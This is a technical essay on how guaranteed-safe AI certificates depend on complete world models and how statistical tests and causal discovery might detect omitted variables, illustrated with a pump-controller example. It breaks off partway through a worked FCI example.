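# Detecting omitted variables and unmodelled causal pathways in formal world models

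## World models, guarantees and what a model can leave out

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers show mathematically, before an AI system acts, that it will stay within agreed limits. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to meet strict certification standards, and supporters of the approach want standards at least as strict for AI systems that could do comparable damage. They doubt that testing alone can show that a system meets them.

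A mathematical proof that a system is safe covers only the causes included in the model of the world it relies on. If the model omits a cause of harm, the system can still do that harm even when every step of the proof is correct. The reliability of the guarantee therefore depends largely on whether a critic can find causes that the model's builders left out. A critic here means any person, statistical test or AI system that looks for faults in a model it did not write.

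### What the verifier checks

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and defined its three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which is a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a proved bound on the probability that it does not.

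In their formal definition, a policy π maps everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. Returning a set lets a modeller who cannot justify one exact probability keep several. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a pressure passes its limit. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Because the only inputs are π and m, the verifier can catch a policy that is dangerous within m but cannot detect that m lacks a variable.

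Dalrymple and colleagues address this gap by requiring the model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too much. They grade ways of building a world model on a scale from 0 to 5, and they do not ask for a complete one, since the detail needed depends on the specification and the setting. But whoever builds the model has to meet the requirement, and the proof does not check whether they have.

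Two years on, guarantees still depend on the model in the same way. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme along these lines. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side. Its world model is a readable program, and verification establishes that the program reproduces the declared dynamics exactly. This moves the gap between model and world, without closing it, into the specification and into perception, the step that turns the world into symbols. An omitted cause falls within that gap because the declared dynamics leave it out.

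### A pump with an unmetered inflow

Suppose a water company wants to hand a pump over from human operators to an automatic controller. (Water and wastewater operations are on Ammann's list of possible applications.) Three quantities matter, each a deviation from its normal value, so that 0 means an ordinary day: the pump setting X, the pressure Y in the pipe, and the flow U from a side channel that has no meter. The true relation is

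Y = 2X + 3U + e

where e stands for small disturbances unrelated to the pump or the inflow.

A model's ontology is the set of variables and possible relations between them that it can express. The engineers' model includes pump settings and pressures. The inflow is an omitted variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but is absent from the model.

The operators could see the side channel. When the inflow was low they raised the pump to hold the pressure up, and over years of logs this habit left a steady statistical relation,

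U = −0.5X + V

with Var(X) = 1 and Var(V) = Var(e) = 0.01. All the quantities follow normal distributions, and X, V and e are independent of one another. The equation does not mean that the pump lowers the inflow. Influence runs from inflow to operator to pump, and one could describe the same logs by X = −1.92U + W, with W a small scatter of the operators' own.

That makes U a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Traditionally, a confounder was any variable, fixed before the action, that was associated with both the action and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject this definition because adjusting for some of these variables creates bias where there was none. They propose that a confounder is a member of some set of prior variables that removes the confounding, where no smaller part of the set would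 remove it. The inflow, U, meets this definition because adjusting for it alone removes the confounding, which remains if we adjust for nothing.

### The omitted-variable bias formula

The engineers fit pressure to pump setting by least squares. To see what slope they get, write the full relation as Y = βX + γU + e and the logged relation as U = δX + V, then substitute:

Y = (β + γδ)X + (γV + e)

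Neither V nor e is correlated with X, so the least-squares slope converges to the coefficient of X as the log grows. This slope equals the true effect of the pump plus a bias, which is the effect of the omitted variable times the slope of that variable on the pump setting. Here the fitted slope is 2 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5. Raising the pump setting by one unit adds 2 to the pressure, but in the logs each such increase came with an average of half a unit less inflow, which lowered the pressure by 1.5.

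Econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula, and it is also known as Cochran's formula. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives it for any number of variables and stresses that it is purely linear algebra. The formula holds whatever the causal relationships are, so calling 2 the effect of the pump and 0.5 a distortion requires a causal claim from outside the algebra. For experiments with a treated group and a control group, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a form that is easier to picture, in which the bias depends on how much the groups differ in their average level of the hidden variable after adjustment for the recorded ones.

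The slope is unbiased if the omitted variable has no effect on the outcome or, as Spanos (2006) notes in *Revisiting the omitted variables argument*, if it is uncorrelated with the variable in the model. The operators created a correlation by responding to the side channel. If they had ignored it, the engineers would have found the correct slope of 2, with a lot of noise around it.

The problem also arises in models more flexible than linear ones, and *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula to them. It shows that the more of the outcome's variation the recorded variables explain, the less room there is for bias. In the pump logs, the setting explains 71% of the variance in pressure. The other 29% still leaves ample room for bias, because inflow and pump setting are almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.98).

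### What happens when the controller takes over

The engineers now have a world model in which pressure is 0.5X plus normal scatter. The scatter is 3V + e, which has variance 9 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10 and standard deviation 0.32. The specification sets a pressure limit of 4, and the policy being checked sets the pump to 3 to meet heavy demand. Under this model, the mean pressure is 1.5 and the limit is 7.9 standard deviations above it, so the verifier correctly calculates, and certifies, a probability of violation near 10⁻¹⁵.

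Then the controller starts work and sets X = 3 whatever the inflow. This is an intervention, because it sets the variable from outside, whereas the logs only show the values the variable took by itself. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) gives the standard formal version. A causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, and an intervention replaces one of them and leaves the rest unchanged. For the pump, the intervention is written do(X = 3), and it replaces the operators' habit with X = 3. The equation for pressure is unchanged, and so is the behaviour of the side channel, whose inflow has mean 0 and variance 0.25 × 1 + 0.01 = 0.26. Pressure is now 6 + 3U + e, with variance 9 × 0.26 + 0.01 = 2.35.

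| | Log entries where X = 3 | Controller sets X = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inflow | −1.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of inflow | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Mean pressure | 1.5 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of pressure | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Probability that pressure exceeds 4 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 90% |

The top row explains the rest. An entry with X = 3 comes from a day when the side channel was nearly dry. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the general point that selecting log entries with a given action also changes the distribution of the hidden variable among them. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) bases a set of formal rules on this difference between seeing and doing. The difference matters for any safety claim that rests on a learned model. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the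 example of a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but the safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse.

Even at the normal setting, X = 0, the pressure would exceed 4 about once in 220 readings under the controller. It practically never did when the operators were in charge, because they habitually compensated. The handover removed this safeguard, which nobody had written down.

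Control engineers have long known a version of this problem. When a plant runs under feedback, its input is correlated with the disturbances that the feedback responds to, and *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) describes how this makes it harder to estimate a model from operating data. One solution is to add a known random signal to the input. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses such a signal as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in the input that is unrelated to the noise. If the water company had nudged the pump at random and compared how pressure and setting each varied with the nudges, it would have recovered the slope of 2 without measuring the inflow. This method requires someone to intervene on the pump. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions lead to reward, Venkatesh and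 Malikopoulos (2025) show in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* that the usual ways of learning a model from logs are inconsistent when an unobserved context influenced the logged actions, so more data of the same kind does not help. Their remedy uses proxies, which are recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden context, and it works only if those proxies meet certain mathematical conditions.

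### Pathways, coverage and fit

An unmodelled pathway is a route by which an action affects an outcome but which the model omits. The inflow is not one, because the pump does not affect it. If the −0.5 instead arose because a harder-working pump pushed water back up the side channel, the inflow would lie on a pathway from pump to pressure. The pump's full effect would then be 0.5, and the certificate would be right even though the model omitted the inflow. A missing pathway causes errors when it behaves differently in use than in the logs, for example if a relief valve jams only at settings the operators never tried.

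The pump differs from this last sort of case, even though a setting of 3 is rare (the operators went that high about once in 740 entries), because the model is right about the entries that exist. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes the two problems with two small examples. In one, a demonstrator always chooses action 0, so two worlds that differ only in the result of action 1 produce the same record. In the other, the demonstrator copies a coin flip that the record omits, so each action appears half the time. The outcome equals the action in one world and the coin in the other. The records match again, but forcing action 1 gives outcome 1 with certainty in the first world and with probability one half in the second. Even a record that includes every action can therefore be insufficient to determine the actions'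 effects when the choice depended on something unrecorded.

A model is misspecified when no choice of parameter values matches the process that produces the data. With slope 0.5 and variance 0.10, the engineers' model matches the logs perfectly. Its residuals, the differences between observed and predicted pressure, are normal, equally spread at every pump setting and uncorrelated with the setting. Under the controller, the process is again a straight line with normal noise, but with slope 2 and variance 2.35. No single choice of parameter values fits both periods, so the model is misspecified only for a history that includes the handover. At the time of verification, the handover has not happened yet.

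Spanos calls a model statistically adequate if its probabilistic assumptions hold for the data, and substantively adequate if it has the right variables and causal relations for the phenomenon. He points out that none of the assumptions behind ordinary linear regression (normality, linearity, constant variance, independence, and parameters that are constant over time) requires the model to include every relevant variable, although textbooks tend to present an omitted variable as a statistical error. The pump model meets all five assumptions on its logs but is substantively inadequate. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe.

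### Three kinds of absence

How hard an omission is to find depends a great deal on how the variable is missing.

The missing variable may be *recorded but unused*, in which case the critic's job is to search existing data for it. For example, the side channel may have had a meter whose readings went to the billing department. The repair is then routine, and fitting pressure to both variables gives slopes of 2 and 3. The estimate is less precise than usual because inflow and pump setting moved so closely together, but a thousand log entries are still enough to estimate the pump's effect to within a few hundredths.

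An omitted variable may be *nameable but unrecorded*, as in the running example. Any of the operators could have named the side channel, and the model's language can express one more flow, but the data include no measurements of it. A critic who thinks of the inflow can ask for a meter, or at least ask how large its effect could be, but otherwise has only two columns of data that fit each other very well. Spanos concedes that with observational data no airtight argument can show that a model includes all the relevant factors, because there are too many candidates.

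A missing cause may instead be *inexpressible* in the model's language. Imagine that the engineers wrote their model in a language for closed pipe networks, where all water enters through pumps. No sentence in that language can describe a side channel, so searching through its sentences will never find one. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) reviews a similar definition from economists who study unawareness, in which a person is unaware of an event when the states in their own picture of the world cannot describe it, although an outside modeller with a larger picture can. Ammann's programme addresses this problem directly by aiming for a "meta-ontology", a common foundation on which many modelling languages can be expressed and combined. If that succeeds, fewer causes will be inexpressible, but someone will still have to identify them.

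*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) quantifies how hard it is for an agent to discover actions missing from its model. It uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, but the agent is initially aware of only some of the states and actions. A special "explore" action may reveal a new action, with a probability that depends on how many actions remain hidden and how many attempts have already failed. If that probability is too low, the agent can never learn to act near-optimally. If it is somewhat higher, learning may take exponential time, and above a further threshold polynomial time is enough. The probability can rise or fall with each failure. It rises for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because each failed attempt rules out a spot, and falls for someone looking for a proof,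 who has growing reason to think there is none.

That setting is easier than the pump case in two ways. First, the agent knows that it is unaware of something. Halpern and colleagues remark that an agent without this knowledge would carry on as before. Second, the agent can deal with a new state when it reaches one, so they treat undiscovered states as a minor problem. The water company has been in the state "low inflow" thousands of times, but nothing in its records shows this.

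### Could a critic have found the inflow?

There are four broad answers. The first is that tests find omissions, because a missing cause usually disturbs the residuals, and models with exactly linear relationships and normal noise, like the pump's, are rare in practice. The second is that the pattern of dependence among the recorded variables, rather than the residuals, can reveal an unmeasured common cause. The third, more pessimistic answer is that some omissions leave no trace in any record, however long, which is provably true of the inflow when only X and Y are logged. VanderWeele and Shpitser lean towards this view when they write that confounding is for the most part not testable without experimental data or strong assumptions. The fourth is to bound the effect of what cannot be found, by widening the model until it allows for anything a missing cause of a given strength could do,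 and certifying the controller against that wider model.

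## The case that missing causes show up in statistical tests

In 1821 the astronomer Alexis Bouvard tabulated the positions of Uranus and found that it was departing from its predicted orbit. He suspected that an unknown planet further out was disturbing it, as *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011) recounts. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently used the residuals of the solar system model, which omitted this cause, to calculate where the unknown planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest identified Neptune close to the predicted place.

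Le Verrier then tried the same reasoning on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun moves by 5,600 arcseconds a century, but Newtonian mechanics predicts only 5,557. He proposed another planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016), a man named Lescarbault announced a sighting and the press called the planet Vulcan, but nobody repeated the sighting. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) notes that the extra motion remained unexplained until 1915, when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it without a new planet.

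The residuals for both Uranus and Mercury were good evidence that something was missing, but they did not show what it was. Neptune was unrecorded, like the inflow in the pump example, but Newtonian mechanics could describe it. It could not describe the cause of Mercury's drift. Positing an unseen planet worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury. According to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014), Karl Popper saw Neptune as an auxiliary hypothesis that sheltered Newton's theory from falsification.

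The people who developed specification tests can accept all this, because they claim only that checking a model's residuals for enough kinds of pattern will usually reveal that the model is wrong, even before anyone knows why. This works because a wrong model usually errs in a pattern. The statisticians George Box and Andrew Gelman made such checking a central part of modelling. James Ramsey, Jerry Hausman, Halbert White and David Hendry built the best-known tests in econometrics, and Spanos argues that modellers should trust an inference only after the model's statistical assumptions have passed tests like these.

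Every test of this kind has a null hypothesis, which is a statement that is true if the model is right. It also has a statistic, a number whose distribution is known when the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the model if the statistic is so extreme that it would rarely occur under the null hypothesis, usually less than 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong in a given way, and it varies a great deal depending on what is wrong with the model.

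### Ramsey's RESET

Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, showed that for several kinds of error in a model the least-squares residuals are still normal but no longer have mean zero. His most popular test, the regression specification error test or RESET, looks for such a mean in three steps:

1. Fit the outcome to the model's variables and save the fitted values.
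2. Fit it again with powers of the fitted values (squares, and often cubes) as extra variables.
3. Compute an F-statistic for whether the powers improve the fit.

The null hypothesis is that the average outcome is a linear function of the model's variables, in which case the powers improve the fit only by chance.

Suppose the pump operators had been less regular, and that the average inflow at a given pump setting was −0.5X + 0.2(X² − 1). Pressure in the logs is then

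Y = 0.5X + 0.6(X² − 1) + scatter

with the same scatter as before, of variance 0.10. A straight line fitted to these logs still has a slope near 0.5, because X and X² are uncorrelated when X is normal with mean zero. The fitted values are multiples of X, so their squares are multiples of X², and RESET in effect estimates the coefficient of 0.6. On 100 records its standard error is about 0.32/(10 × √2), or 0.022, which gives a t-value near 27. Anything beyond about 2 leads to rejection, so RESET would catch this omission on any realistic log.

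On the original logs, where the average inflow is exactly −0.5X, RESET is no more likely to reject the model than it would be if the model were perfect. Wooldridge (2011), in *Interpretation RESET-Test*, explains why. If the outcome is linear in a recorded variable x and an omitted variable z, and the average of z at each x is linear in x, then the average outcome is also linear in x. Powers of x then add nothing, even though the slope is generally wrong. Wooldridge concludes that RESET tests only functional form and that nobody should expect it to have systematic power against omitted variables. *RESET* (2022) illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 records of wages and education, where the test gave a p-value of 0.94 despite an omitted variable built into the data.

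The objection is that RESET detects curvature, not omission. A defender can reply that the two usually occur together. The average of a hidden variable at each value of the recorded one is exactly linear only under special conditions, such as when the variables are jointly normal, and the behaviour of real operators does not meet them. Operators ignore small changes in the inflow, run into the pump's upper limit, and overreact to alarms. Each of these bends the relation between inflow and pump setting, and RESET can detect even a slight bend. With 100 records, it would reject 80% of the time if the coefficient of 0.2 were only 0.02, and with 10,000 records it would do so at 0.002. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) also uses nonlinear data to look for hidden confounders. It compares two regression coefficients and does not need records from more than one environment.

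This reply is fair but limited. In engineering, controllers and operators commonly respond in proportion to a disturbance, which produces the straight-line relation that RESET misses. RESET also cannot distinguish a curve caused by a hidden inflow from a curve in the pump's own effect.

An engineer who misreads the rejection may make the same kind of mistake as the astronomers who proposed the planet Vulcan. The obvious repair is to add X² to the model. RESET then no longer rejects the model, but the fault it correctly detected remains. At a pump setting of 2, the repaired model predicts a mean pressure of 2.8 and a chance of about 7 in 100,000 of exceeding the limit of 4. If the controller holds the pump at 2 whatever the inflow, the true mean is 4 and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 37%.

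### Instruments and Hausman's test

A third column of data can reveal what can't be seen in the first two. Suppose W, the small scatter in the operators' settings, came from the price of electricity, because they ran the pump a little harder when power was cheap. If price has no other connection with pressure or inflow, it can serve as an instrument in place of the random nudges the company never made.

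Two-stage least squares, the usual instrumental-variable method, first predicts the pump setting from the price and then regresses pressure on the predicted setting. With one instrument, the estimate equals the covariance of price and pressure divided by the covariance of price and pump setting, and it converges to the true effect of 2.

Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, turned such comparisons into a test. The null hypothesis for the pump is that the omitted part of pressure is unrelated to the pump setting. In that case least squares and the instrumental method both converge to the right slope, and least squares is the more precise. If the null hypothesis is false, only the instrumental estimate converges to the right slope. Hausman's key result is that an efficient estimate, one with the smallest possible variance in large samples, is uncorrelated with its difference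 from any less efficient one when the null hypothesis is true. The variance of the difference is therefore just the difference of the two variances. SAS's *Hausman Specification Test* gives the statistic in matrix form, which for a single slope reduces to

m = (b₁ − b₀)² / (V₁ − V₀)

where b₀ and V₀ are the efficient estimate and its variance, and b₁ and V₁ belong to the other one. At the 5% level the test rejects if m exceeds 3.84.

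With 1,000 pump records, least squares gives an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01. The instrumental estimate is near 2 with a standard error of 0.25. It is less precise because price explains only 4% of the variation in pump setting. The difference of 1.5 makes m about 37, so the test rejects firmly. With 100 records, m is only about 3.7, and the test would miss the omission about half the time.

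Such a weak instrument can also make the usual normal approximation unreliable. To check for this, Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025), in *bootstrap diagnostic tests*, simulate the estimate many times from the fitted model and test whether the simulated values follow a normal distribution. They designed the check for problems such as weak instruments, so passing it gives no information about whether a variable is missing.

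A regression form of the test, described by Woutersen and Hausman (2018) in *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests*, makes much better use of the pump data. The analyst regresses the pump setting on the price, adds the residual to the pressure regression, and tests whether its coefficient is zero. With one instrument, this gives the same t-value as adding the price itself. For the pump, that t-value is about 30 with only 100 records. Operators run the pump harder when power is cheap, so if two days have the same setting, the day with cheaper power must have had more inflow. Otherwise, the operators would have set the pump higher that day. Price therefore predicts pressure at a given pump setting, although it has no direct effect on pressure.

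The pump is an unusually favourable case because price and setting together determine the inflow exactly. In one simulation with 200 observations, Woutersen and Hausman found that the ordinary test rejected a false null hypothesis only 13% of the time. Their improved version, which estimates the variance differently, rejected it 34% of the time.

All of this depends on price having no unmodelled effect on pressure. Suppose that factories along the pipe draw more water when electricity is cheap, and that this lowers the pressure by 1.56 for every unit that cheap power raises the pump setting. Least squares and the instrumental method then both give 0.44, so Hausman's test finds no disagreement even though both estimates are badly wrong.

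A bad instrument can also cause a false alarm. If the true slope were 0.5 and there were no side channel, but cheap power raised pressure through some other route by 1.5 per unit, least squares would give 0.56 and the instrumental estimate would be 2. The test would reject, and anyone who trusted the instrument would replace a nearly correct slope with a wrong one. *A Misuse of Specification Tests* (2022) proves the general result that Hausman's test may reject when the efficient estimate is asymptotically unbiased and the other is biased, so a rejection does not show which estimate to keep.

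### Checking the instruments

When a model has more instruments than variables that need them, the analyst can check the instruments against each other. Sargan proposed the test in 1958 and Hansen generalised it in 1982. The null hypothesis is that the model is linear and that no instrument is correlated with the model's error. In the simplest version, the analyst computes the two-stage least-squares residuals, regresses them on all the instruments, and multiplies the number of records by the share of variance that this regression explains. When the null hypothesis is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus instruments.

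Suppose half of the variation in W came from price and half from the duty roster, because some operators ran the pump harder than others. If the factories respond to price as above, price alone gives a slope of 0.44 and the roster alone gives 2. On 1,000 records the Sargan–Hansen statistic is about 38, and the threshold is again 3.84. But if the roster had an equally strong route to pressure other than through W, say because the operators who ran the pump harder worked when customers used more water, both instruments would give 0.44 and the test would pass. The test detects disagreement between instruments, so it has no power when they share the same bias.

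The test is unavailable with a single instrument, because two-stage least squares chooses the slope that makes the residuals uncorrelated with that instrument. In *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025, revised April 2026) get around this by making the stronger assumption that the error averages zero at every value of the instrument. This rules out curved relations between the two as well as linear ones. Their null hypothesis is that some slope satisfies this assumption.

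The test splits the records into two parts. On the first part, the analyst computes the instrumental residuals and trains a machine-learning method, such as a random forest, to predict them from the instrument. On the second part, the analyst multiplies each residual by its predicted value and adds up the products. If the model is right, the predictions are fitted noise and the products cancel out, apart from chance. A large positive sum means the instrument predicts the errors. The false-alarm rate is correct in large samples even when the learning method is poor, but the test has power only if the method picks up some real signal.

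Scheidegger and colleagues applied the test to a well-known study of education and wages, where the instrument is whether a person grew up near a four-year college. When the model left out the square of work experience, all but one of the procedures they compared rejected it. Those procedures clearly succeeded in detecting an omission, though one of the "recorded but unused" sort. For the standard version, which includes the square, the main test did not reject, but a variant designed for weak instruments rejected at every candidate value of the slope.

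They also work out exactly what their test misses. It has no power if the part of the outcome the model gets wrong depends on the instrument in the same way as the predicted explanatory variable does. This is true of the factories, because the pump setting and the factories' demand both change linearly with price, so a different slope absorbs the whole error. The test could catch the factories if they increased their demand only when the price fell below some threshold.

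### Uneven scatter and sudden shifts

A missing cause can leave a model's average prediction intact but change the scatter around it. White's information matrix test (1982) is sensitive to this change. If a probability model is correctly specified, the variance of the log-likelihood's slope and the negative of its curvature agree on average. Both measure how much information the data contain about a parameter. The test's null hypothesis is that the model is correct, and its statistic measures the gap between these two quantities, allowing for sampling error.

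For a straight line through the origin with normal errors of variance σ², the comparison for the slope comes down to the average of

x²(r² − σ²)

where r is the residual. This average is near zero if the residuals are equally spread at all pump settings, and positive if they are more spread out at extreme settings. Suppose that water temperature, which nobody recorded, made the pump more effective on some days than on others, so that the slope varied with a standard deviation of 0.2. The residual variance would then be 0.10 at the normal setting and 0.26 at a setting of 2. RESET would usually pass the model because the average pressure is still on a straight line, while the information matrix test would reject it given enough records. In the original pump logs the variance is 0.10 at every setting and the test passes.

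*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) lists omitted variables, nonlinearity and heterogeneity among the faults the test can detect, and notes that the analyst does not have to specify an alternative. Economists rarely use the test, however, and Schumann (2026) gives three reasons in *The Panel Information Matrix Test*. It often rejects too many correct models in small samples, it is awkward to compute because it needs third derivatives of the likelihood, and it tends to react to unmodelled differences between individuals when the analyst is interested in the shape of the distribution. The third is hardly a drawback for someone looking for missing causes, since an unmodelled difference between individuals may well be the effect of a missing cause.

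Schumann's version is for data that follow many individuals over time. It gives each individual a separate constant, which removes the influence of hidden characteristics that never change, and tests what remains using only first and second derivatives. A water company with fifty pumping stations could use it to look for faults in the model beyond fixed differences between stations. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, address a different weakness: the number of quantities to compare grows quickly with the size of the model. Their tests, developed for models of students' skills, have only one or two degrees of freedom however complex the model is.

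Hendry's indicator saturation tests for missing causes that act at particular times. The null hypothesis is that the same equation holds for the whole dataset. The analyst creates an indicator for every observation, a variable equal to 1 for that observation and 0 elsewhere. A dataset of 100 observations is too small to fit all 100 indicators at once, so the analyst adds them in blocks, keeps the significant ones from each block, and then tests those together. At a 1% significance level, a correct model with 100 observations retains about one indicator by chance. A later version uses step variables, which are 0 before a certain date and 1 afterwards, and is better at detecting lasting changes.

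If a landslide upstream had raised the side channel's inflow by 0.3 halfway through the logs, with no change in how the operators set the pump, pressure would have risen by 0.9. A step indicator at that date would have a t-value of about 14 with 100 records. It would also give the engineers a date to look up, which is often a better clue to a missing cause than the shape of a curve. If the side channel had behaved the same way throughout, as in the original example, the procedure would find nothing.

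### Simulated data and the discrepancy term

A posterior predictive check is more flexible, since the critic can choose any feature of the data to test. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for Bayesian models, which give a probability distribution over their parameters after seeing the data. The critic draws parameter values from that distribution, simulates a complete dataset from each draw, and computes a chosen statistic on every simulated dataset and on the real one. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. The null hypothesis is that the real data came from the fitted model.

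For the curved variant of the pump, an engineer might choose the average residual on days when the pump setting was more than 1.5 above or below normal, which covers about 13 of 100 records. In data simulated from the straight-line model, this average varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25. In the real logs it is about 1.7, and almost no simulated dataset would produce an average that large. Li and colleagues stress that the statistic has to suit the model. For example, the ratio of variance to mean is a natural choice for a model of counts that assumes the two are equal. Choosing a suitable statistic takes expertise, although language models can now write such checks too. With the original pump logs, no statistic computed from setting and pressure would help, because the fitted model reproduces their joint distribution.

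Tests of this kind end in a verdict on the model. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed estimating the error instead, in work on computer simulations of physical systems. They write

observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

where θ stands for the unknown physical parameters and δ, the discrepancy, is an unknown smooth function of the conditions x. The simulator no longer has to be right, and the data show where it tends to be wrong. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which lets δ take almost any smooth shape.

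In the pump example this becomes Y = θX + δ(X) + noise. A slope of 0.5 with no discrepancy fits the logs perfectly, and so does a slope of 2 with δ(X) = −1.5X. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior distribution for δ. A standard prior centred on zero gives more weight to small discrepancies, and hence to the slope of 0.5.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan demonstrated the problem in 2014 with a simple machine. In their simulator, the work the machine delivers is θ times the effort x. In reality, friction takes a growing share, so the output is 0.65x/(1 + x/20). Fitting the simulator without a discrepancy term gives a θ near 0.57 instead of the true 0.65, and extra data only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong value. A generic smooth discrepancy term did not solve this. The estimate became reliable after they added realistic knowledge about the discrepancy, such as that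 it is zero at zero effort and grows more negative as effort increases.

For the water company, the equivalent would be learning that operators used to raise the pump when another water source ran low. A modeller could then give δ a prior that slopes downwards, and the model would allow for a slope well above 0.5. But anyone who knows this has already found most or all of the omission, so the discrepancy term is useful for modelling a suspected omission but does little to help find one.

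### Using several tests together

It makes sense to run many tests, since each misses something different. But Hillier (1990), in *On Multiple Diagnostic Procedures for the Linear Model*, considered software that automatically printed up to ten diagnostic tests and argued that the results are hard to interpret jointly. If ten independent tests are run at the 5% level, at least one will reject a correct model about 40% of the time. Li and colleagues guard against this with a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows but sacrifices some power.

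Hillier's main concern was diagnosing which faults a model has. A model that fails the tests for two different faults may have only one of them, because tests designed separately can reject the same datasets. Failing a general-purpose test implies only that at least one fault is present. A procedure that identifies every combination of faults needs a separate region of possible results for each combination, or 63 regions for six kinds of fault. The statistician David Freedman was even more pessimistic about diagnostics, arguing that they cannot have much power unless the analyst narrows down the possible faults in advance.

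Experimental data make it easier to tell hidden confounding from a badly chosen functional form. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) tests a model learned from observational records twice, first against a randomised trial and then against observational records held back from fitting. In simulations with a hidden confounder, the model increasingly failed against the trial as the sample grew but still fit the held-back records. When the functional form was wrong, the model failed both tests.

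The pump model would pass a test on held-back logs, however many there were. But if the company set the pump at random for 25 days, over its usual range and without compensating for the inflow, the estimated slope would be near 2, with a standard error of 0.31. That is nearly five standard errors from the model's 0.5. The trial would carry some risk, because without compensation the pressure would exceed the limit of 4 on about one day in 18.

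## The case that hidden causes can be inferred from patterns in data

Causal discovery methods identify which causal structures could have produced the dependences among recorded variables, whereas specification tests look for faults in an existing model. Judea Pearl, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and others developed causal discovery as a field from the late 1980s. Some patterns of dependence can be produced only by structures that include an unrecorded variable. A critic who finds such a pattern learns that a cause is missing and which recorded variables it affects, without having to guess what it is. One of the field's major successes, according to the 2023 review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, is the development of methods that do not assume every common cause is measured.

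### Causal graphs and two assumptions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives no further information about the other. For normally distributed variables with linear relations, like the pump's, this means their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after adjusting both for the third, is zero.

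The *Markov condition* connects the graph to the data by stating that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. We can then work out which independences a graph implies by following the paths between two variables. In a chain A → B → C, or a fork A ← B → C, A and C are dependent along the path until we condition on B. In A → B ← C, B is called a collider, and A and C are independent along the path unless we condition on B or on something B affects. For example, inflow and electricity price are unrelated, but both affect the pump setting, so if the operators set the pump high on a day when power was expensive, the inflow was probably low.

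The converse assumption, *faithfulness*, is that every independence in the data follows from the shape of the graph, and that none arises because two effects happen to cancel out.

Spirtes, Meek and Richardson note in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013, first presented in 1995) that the Markov condition generally fails in systems with feedback. The pump example avoids this problem only because the operators watched the side channel. If they had watched the pressure gauge instead, pump and pressure would have influenced each other, and the graph would need separate variables for each moment in time.

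### The FCI algorithm by hand

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, uses both assumptions to look for hidden causes. To see it succeed, suppose that the pressure gauge is on a neighbouring pipe, which the side channel feeds but the pump does not. Four quantities are on record:

- W, the part of the pump setting that depends on the price of electricity
- X, the pump setting
- Y, the pressure in the neighbouring pipe
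- Z, the water drawn from that pipe by one metered customer, which accounts for half the variance of the small disturbances e

The inflow U is unrecorded. It affects X through the operators and Y directly, so the true graph is W → X ← U → Y ← Z, and Y = 3U + e.

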